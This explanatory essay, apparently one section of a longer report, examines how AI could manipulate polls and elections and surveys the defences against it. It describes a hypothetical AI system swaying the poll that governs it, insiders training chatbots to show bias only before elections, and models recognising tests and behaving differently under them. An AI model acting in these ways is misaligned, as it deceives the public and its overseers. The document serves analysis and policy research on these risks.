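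Letting a randomly chosen person decide can allow mild preferences to override strong ones. Suppose 95 people would slightly enjoy a joke about illness, a gain of 1 point each, and 5 would find it deeply hurtful, a loss of 100 points each. The joke does far more harm than good, but a randomly chosen person would pick it 95% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss from this method has no upper limit. They found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because those data contained no such lopsided conflicts. Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the system had chosen its answers at random.

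Strategyproof methods assume that each rater is one person acting alone. If 5% of accounts are fakes that vote together, they can decide every question on which genuine voters are split by less than about 5 points. If the developer instead follows the vote of a randomly chosen account on each question, the fakes decide 5% of all questions, including ones on which nearly everyone else disagrees with them.

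### Defences for a poll that governs

Several defences could make a binding poll harder to manipulate, but each covers only some of the points of attack.

| Defence | Mainly protects | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | who answers | what is asked, what people believe |
| Random selection | who answers | what is asked, what people believe |
| In-person deliberation | who answers and, in part, what they believe | what is asked, who chooses the speakers |
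| Delays and repeated votes | what people believe | whose opinions count, what is asked |
| Limits on what one result can change | no single point, but makes every attack less rewarding | who sets the limits |

None of them protects the announcement of the result. Publishing the anonymous answers and the counting method helps, since outsiders can then repeat the calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their data. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the published answers were the ones people gave.

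**Proof of personhood** lets a pollster enforce one vote per person without learning who anyone is. One design works as follows:

1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example with a passport or an iris scan, and registers a secret key stored on the person's phone.
2. When the person votes, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a registered key, without revealing which one.
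3. The phone also combines the key with the name of the poll to produce a code. The same key always gives the same code in one poll, so the pollster can reject a second vote. It gives an unrelated code in the next poll, so nobody can link the two votes.

This would stop one person from casting thousands of votes, but not from buying thousands of other people's votes. If a million people vote and one side leads by a percentage point, an attacker needs just over 10,000 extra votes. At $50 each, they would cost about $500,000, which a large company might pay to change a rule it disliked. A dishonest issuer could also invent people or refuse to enrol opponents.

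**Random selection** makes most purchased accounts useless, because the organiser decides whom to ask. In a citizens' assembly, organisers typically invite people at random, then select from those who accept so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 such members. It recommended changing the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. That year, the organisers discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts, though this happened after the assembly had finished its work on abortion.

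Another weakness is that an organised movement can be overrepresented if its members accept the invitation more often than other people do. If a movement makes up 1% of the population and all its members accept, but only 4% of other people do, it would make up about a fifth of the volunteers. Matching the group to the population by age and sex would not correct this. Organisers could also match volunteers by their opinions on the issue, but members of the movement could lie about theirs.

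A small assembly also measures public opinion imprecisely. With 100 members, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so a narrow majority is weak evidence of what most of the public thinks. Requiring a two-thirds vote would help. If the public were evenly split, fewer than one in a thousand random groups of 100 would have 67 people on the same side.

**In-person deliberation** gives members time to hear opposing experts and question them. An AI agent cannot attend, and a member who arrives with a false belief may hear it corrected. But the organisers have great influence over the outcome because they choose the speakers and write the briefing papers. Members can also ask a chatbot about what they heard once they are home. And once their names are known, 100 people are much easier to lobby, bribe or threaten than a whole electorate.

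**Delays and repeated votes** help protect against manipulation because most of a chatbot's effect on opinion fades within months. If a new rule had to win two polls six months apart, a campaign would have to persuade people twice. This is weaker protection against a chatbot that people use every day, which can keep renewing the effect. Requiring two wins also favours people who like the existing rules, because they can block a change by winning only one poll.

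**Limits on what one result can change** make manipulation less worthwhile. In the transport example, suppose the poll could redirect only a fifth of the budget, reducing the difference between the two scores from 9 points to 1.8. The system would then gain 0.9 points by raising the chance of the easier goal by 50 percentage points, less than the 1 point it would lose by doing so.

Baum suggests a different kind of limit, under which an AI system follows the public's wishes only where this would not significantly reduce people's total well-being. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, also argues that a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives should come first. It acknowledges that this would rule out a vast range of preferences people actually hold.

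Such limits restrict an honest majority as much as a manipulated one, and whoever writes them gains power that the poll was supposed to give the public. An attacker can also get around a limit on the size of each change by winning several small changes in a row. The city could prevent this by capping the total change over several years, but residents might then have to wait years to undo a mistake.

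## What changes as AI grows stronger than the institutions that measure opinion

The bots in the UK vaping consultation left every text box empty. A more capable program would have filled them in, and officials might never have noticed the fake responses. Such a program would have helped the legislators who redrew North Carolina's districts much less, because their advantage was the legal right to choose the map.

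| Case | Point of attack | Attacker | What exposed it, or could | Would more capability help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgewood's invented polls | what is reported | unknown forgers | a tip, then wrong ID numbers in the data | yes, with better data files and paperwork |
| Westwood's survey-taking agent | who answers | a researcher with a commercial model | newer tests, but not attention checks | yes, but the attacker still needs accounts |
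| Bots in the UK vaping consultation | who answers | an unknown sender with a simple program | duplicates and empty text boxes | yes, greatly |
| Chatbots in persuasion experiments | what people believe | researchers with commercial models | a comparison group, but nothing in the answers | yes, if people keep listening |
| Covert TikTok campaign in Romania | what people believe | paid promoters and fake accounts | accounts that became active together | yes for hiding the accounts, unclear for winning votes |
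| North Carolina's 2016 district map | how votes are combined | state legislators | 3,000 random maps | hardly |
| Flattering version of GPT-4o | what is asked (a click shows liking, not benefit) | OpenAI's training process, unintentionally | early use and feedback, within two days | probably, by flattering only those who reward it |
| AI system bound by a residents' poll (hypothetical) | what people believe | the system itself | a poll of residents it had not contacted | yes |
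| Hacked count of paper ballots (hypothetical) | what is reported | a hacker | a hand check of randomly chosen ballots | hardly |

More capable AI helps an attacker most when pollsters or officials can judge a response only by its content, and least when the attack needs something software cannot supply, such as a legislative majority or a place in a random sample.

### The argument that stronger AI will capture binding polls

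The case against letting polls decide policy in a world of very capable AI rests on four premises:

1. Once a government or company has promised to act on a poll, anyone affected by the decision can gain by moving the result.
2. Pollsters catch fake answers through the attacker's mistakes, and a more capable attacker makes fewer.
3. If the attacker persuades people instead, they answer honestly, so there is no false answer to catch.
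4. The strongest AI systems improve faster than the institutions that run polls.

If all four are true, then beyond some gap in capability the result depends mainly on what the strongest optimiser wants.

Binding results attract manipulation. A company that would gain $200 million from a rule could spend up to $10 million, more than twice the cost of the broadband industry's campaign against net neutrality, to raise its chance of getting the rule by 5 percentage points. But the same reward also attracts honest campaigners and gives opponents a reason to expose cheating, so the size of the reward does not determine who will win.

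Many of the attacks in the table were discovered because of mistakes that a better program would avoid. Random samples and ballot audits do not depend on such mistakes. The second premise is therefore strong for opt-in polls and open consultations but weak for random samples and audited elections.

Even if officials removed every fake comment from a public consultation, they could still misread what the public wants. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a hypothetical consultation in which officials verify every sender's identity but most people use AI to write their comments. Officials have often taken a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that its sender knows or cares a lot about the subject. That sign becomes less reliable once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds.

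When persuasion works, checking people's answers does not reveal it, though there may be other evidence, such as what a chatbot wrote to them. Attackers also can't count on more persuasion having more effect. Velez and colleagues ran an experiment with a secretly biased assistant and grouped participants by how many openings their earlier conversations had offered for its message. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

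Whether AI is outpacing the institutions depends on which defence they use. Tests for AI respondents must be constantly updated, but rolling dice to choose which ballots to audit works as well as it ever did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

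The argument is already plausible for a binding opt-in poll on a close question, where a few dozen fake respondents could decide the result. It is weaker for a random sample of a large country, because an attacker would have to change the minds of millions of people, and nobody has shown that AI can do this.

### Errors that grow with pressure, and deliberate attacks

A poll can mislead a government even if nobody attacks it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law:

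- **Regressional:** the options that score highest are partly lucky.
- **Extremal:** the pursuit of a high score leads to unusual conditions, in which the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- **Causal:** the people using the measure raise the score in a way that does nothing for the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone else, with different aims, exploits the measure.

Suppose a city polls residents on 100 proposals and adopts the most popular one. True support for the proposals varies around the average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and polling error has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If both follow a bell curve, then

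expected true lead over the average = measured lead × 5² / (5² + 2.5²) = 0.8 × measured lead

A proposal that polls 12 points above average is really about 9.6 points above it. The city has still chosen well, and it can correct for the luck that raised the proposal's poll result. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome.

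Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because they can appear suddenly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Similarly, 60% support for a government usually means that most people like it, while 99% support may mean that they are afraid to say otherwise. A ministry would make a causal error if it surveyed people just after they received their tax refunds, since its satisfaction score might rise without any service getting better.

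A government can limit all these errors by relying less on the poll. This also makes a successful attack less valuable, but it does not stop an outside attacker, who decides how much effort to put into manipulating the poll. This is the main practical reason to treat deliberate attacks separately.

The adversarial variant also covers people who respond to a badly chosen reward. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. A city creates a similar problem if it rewards an AI system for achieving whatever residents vote for and lets the system influence the vote.

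*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that it depends on who is acting while the other three categories describe statistical patterns. This criticism is fair, since attackers do their damage through those other three. But it still matters who is acting, because an attacker can look for the conditions in which a measure fails.

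The harm also depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pursuing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that the difference depends on how likely very large errors are. Chance error in a random sample of 1,500 people hardly ever exceeds 5 points, but the error in a consultation open to bots has no such limit, as the flood of responses about vaping showed.

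### Three stages of influence

Stronger AI could affect the measurement of opinion first by making known tricks easier to carry out, then by making some attacks undetectable, and finally by making what people want depend on the AI itself.

Researchers and journalists have already seen AI make existing tactics cheaper. Campaigns use it to text thousands of voters a day, and an AI agent can complete a survey for a few cents. Both used to require paying far more workers.

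The evidence that AI can attack polls undetected comes from tests. One survey-taking agent passed every detection test it attempted, though its designer had studied all of those tests beforehand. Nobody has documented an undetected attack on a real poll, but such an attack would normally become known only if the attacker or someone else who knew about it disclosed it.

A pollster can estimate how many AI agents its checks miss by hiring someone to plant some in a poll. Suppose the checks catch 60 of 100 planted agents, along with 30 others. If the checks work equally well on both groups, there were about 50 other agents and the checks missed 20 of them. The number missed would be higher if the real attackers were more skilled than the hired ones.

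The third stage is mostly a prediction. *Polarization by Design* (2025) explores it with a mathematical model in which an elite pays to change the public's preferences so that it can win later policy decisions. As AI lowers the cost of persuasion, the elite can choose to shape public opinion instead of taking it as given. In the model, the elite's interventions push society towards greater polarisation, and cheaper persuasion speeds this up.

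The model shows what could follow if mass persuasion became cheap and effective. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the hidden effect was small, and weekly surveys gave no clear sign that it was growing. But eight weeks with one biased assistant cannot show what would happen if most people got their news and advice from a few AI systems for years. By then, researchers might have no comparison group left to show what people would otherwise have wanted.

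### Elections that continue but lose their force

Some writers expect AI to make elections irrelevant even if nobody tampers with the votes. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum essay, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would destroy the balance of power that democracy depends on. Whoever controlled an ASI could defeat the army and ignore the legislature, so democracy would survive only if the controller allowed it.

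The essay sees two possible ways out:

- Many people could control AI at every stage of its development, with progress slow enough that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one.
- Developers could build an ASI that protected democracy even against its owners. They would then have trouble correcting any mistake in its design.

This argument is about force and does not require anyone to rig a poll. One commenter goes further and claims that an ASI could easily manipulate public opinion to get any political result it wanted, without breaking the law. Neither the essay nor the comment offers evidence that persuasion can be that powerful. Persuasion had much smaller effects in experiments, and they mostly faded, though the experiments tested far weaker systems.

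*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how citizens could gradually lose influence over their governments without a sudden leap in AI or a seizure of power. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to serve them. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems for advice and for drafting and implementing laws. More accurate polls would not solve this problem, because a government could know what people wanted and still have little reason to act on it.

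Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so existing institutions can survive this kind of change. But Norway still needed its citizens' work, which a country with very capable AI might not.

In a podcast interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might look in the United States. Political parties would choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies, and voters without jobs would elect whoever offered them the most generous benefits. A few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and shape what people believed.

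Hadshar accepts that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose from such a concentration of power and so would have reason to prevent it. But people might react too slowly, fail to notice what was happening, or be preoccupied with a war or unemployment. Some might also be getting rich enough not to object.

### What the replies assume

People who think these fears are overstated point out that defenders can use AI too. Suppose a test catches 99% of AI agents but wrongly flags 2% of people. In a poll of 1,600 that includes 16 agents, it would flag nearly all the agents and about 32 people. The pollster could discard everyone it flagged and lose only 3% of the sample, though this would bias the poll if the 32 people had unusual views. The same test would be less useful in an election, because officials cannot turn away 2% of voters on suspicion.

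This reply assumes that defenders have AI as good as the attackers'. Hadshar would give legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the most advanced systems, so that the executive is not alone in having them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that even a modest amount of teaching about AI also helps citizens defend themselves.

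The effects of rival AI systems on voters might also cancel out, as those of rival campaigns' chatbots can. This assumes the systems are about equally persuasive, reach the same voters and argue for opposite outcomes. AI companies might all favour lighter regulation of AI, for example, leaving no equally strong system to argue against it.

The evidence so far gives little support to the hope that truth would give one side an advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with how far people's opinions moved. A commenter on the forum essay is more hopeful, and suggests that an ASI might find it easier to move people towards things they would approve of on reflection than towards arbitrary goals.

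People's limited attention provides some protection against manipulation. According to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 6% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade, so even a very persuasive message has little effect if few people read it.

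This protection depends on people's current habits, which a governing poll could change. If residents voted on city policy every month, many might ask a chatbot for advice each time. A biased chatbot would then reach them when their opinions counted most.

Physical and legal checks are the hardest for an attacker to overcome. Intelligence alone cannot alter the marks on paper in a locked room, but officials have to guard the room and judges have to enforce the law. An attacker can try to bribe or persuade them, or help elect politicians who will replace them. North Carolina's Supreme Court reversed its decision on partisan maps after an election changed its majority. Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions do not automatically keep one another in check, since companies can use wealth to change laws and governments can use laws to shape culture.

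### Insiders who control the models

All these protections are weaker if the people who control the strongest AI systems want to influence the result. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, where they were too blatant to miss.

A more careful insider might be a company's leader or an employee with access to the model, perhaps under pressure from a government. They could change the chatbot's hidden instructions, make it favour certain sources or train it to be biased. The training could make the bias appear only in the month before an election, or only for users in certain states, so that tests before the model's release would miss it.

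Velez and colleagues argue that insiders face a trade-off, because subtle persuasion has little effect and forceful persuasion is easy to notice. They took messages that users had sent to the biased assistant and generated two replies to each, one subtle and one openly persuasive. A reward model trained to predict what users like scored the subtle replies clearly higher. A company that favoured one party on every subject would also give outsiders more chances to spot the bias.

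The trade-off may be weaker than this suggests. People given the biased assistant said they were less willing to keep using it, but during the experiment they used it about as much as other participants used the unmodified one.

An insider at an AI company could also tamper with the model that pollsters use to detect fake respondents, so that it lets some through. Pollsters can reduce this risk by using models from several companies.

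### Measuring persuasion when models recognise tests

Regulators need to know how persuasive a model is before they can decide whether it is dangerous. Measuring persuasiveness may become harder as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, which makes reliable oversight more important.

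cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test conversations, reviewers who examined the model's internal activity judged that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, or by how much.

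A model that recognised a persuasion test might argue less forcefully than usual. If it normally shifted opinion by 14 points, but recognised half of the tests and was only half as persuasive in those, researchers would measure an average shift of 10.5 points. These figures are hypothetical, and the tests of Mythos 5.2 did not measure persuasion.

A field experiment, in which people bring their own questions and use the chatbot for ordinary tasks, should be harder for models to recognise. But Velez and colleagues' experiment took twelve weeks. A developer could release a more persuasive model before researchers had finished such a study of the previous one.
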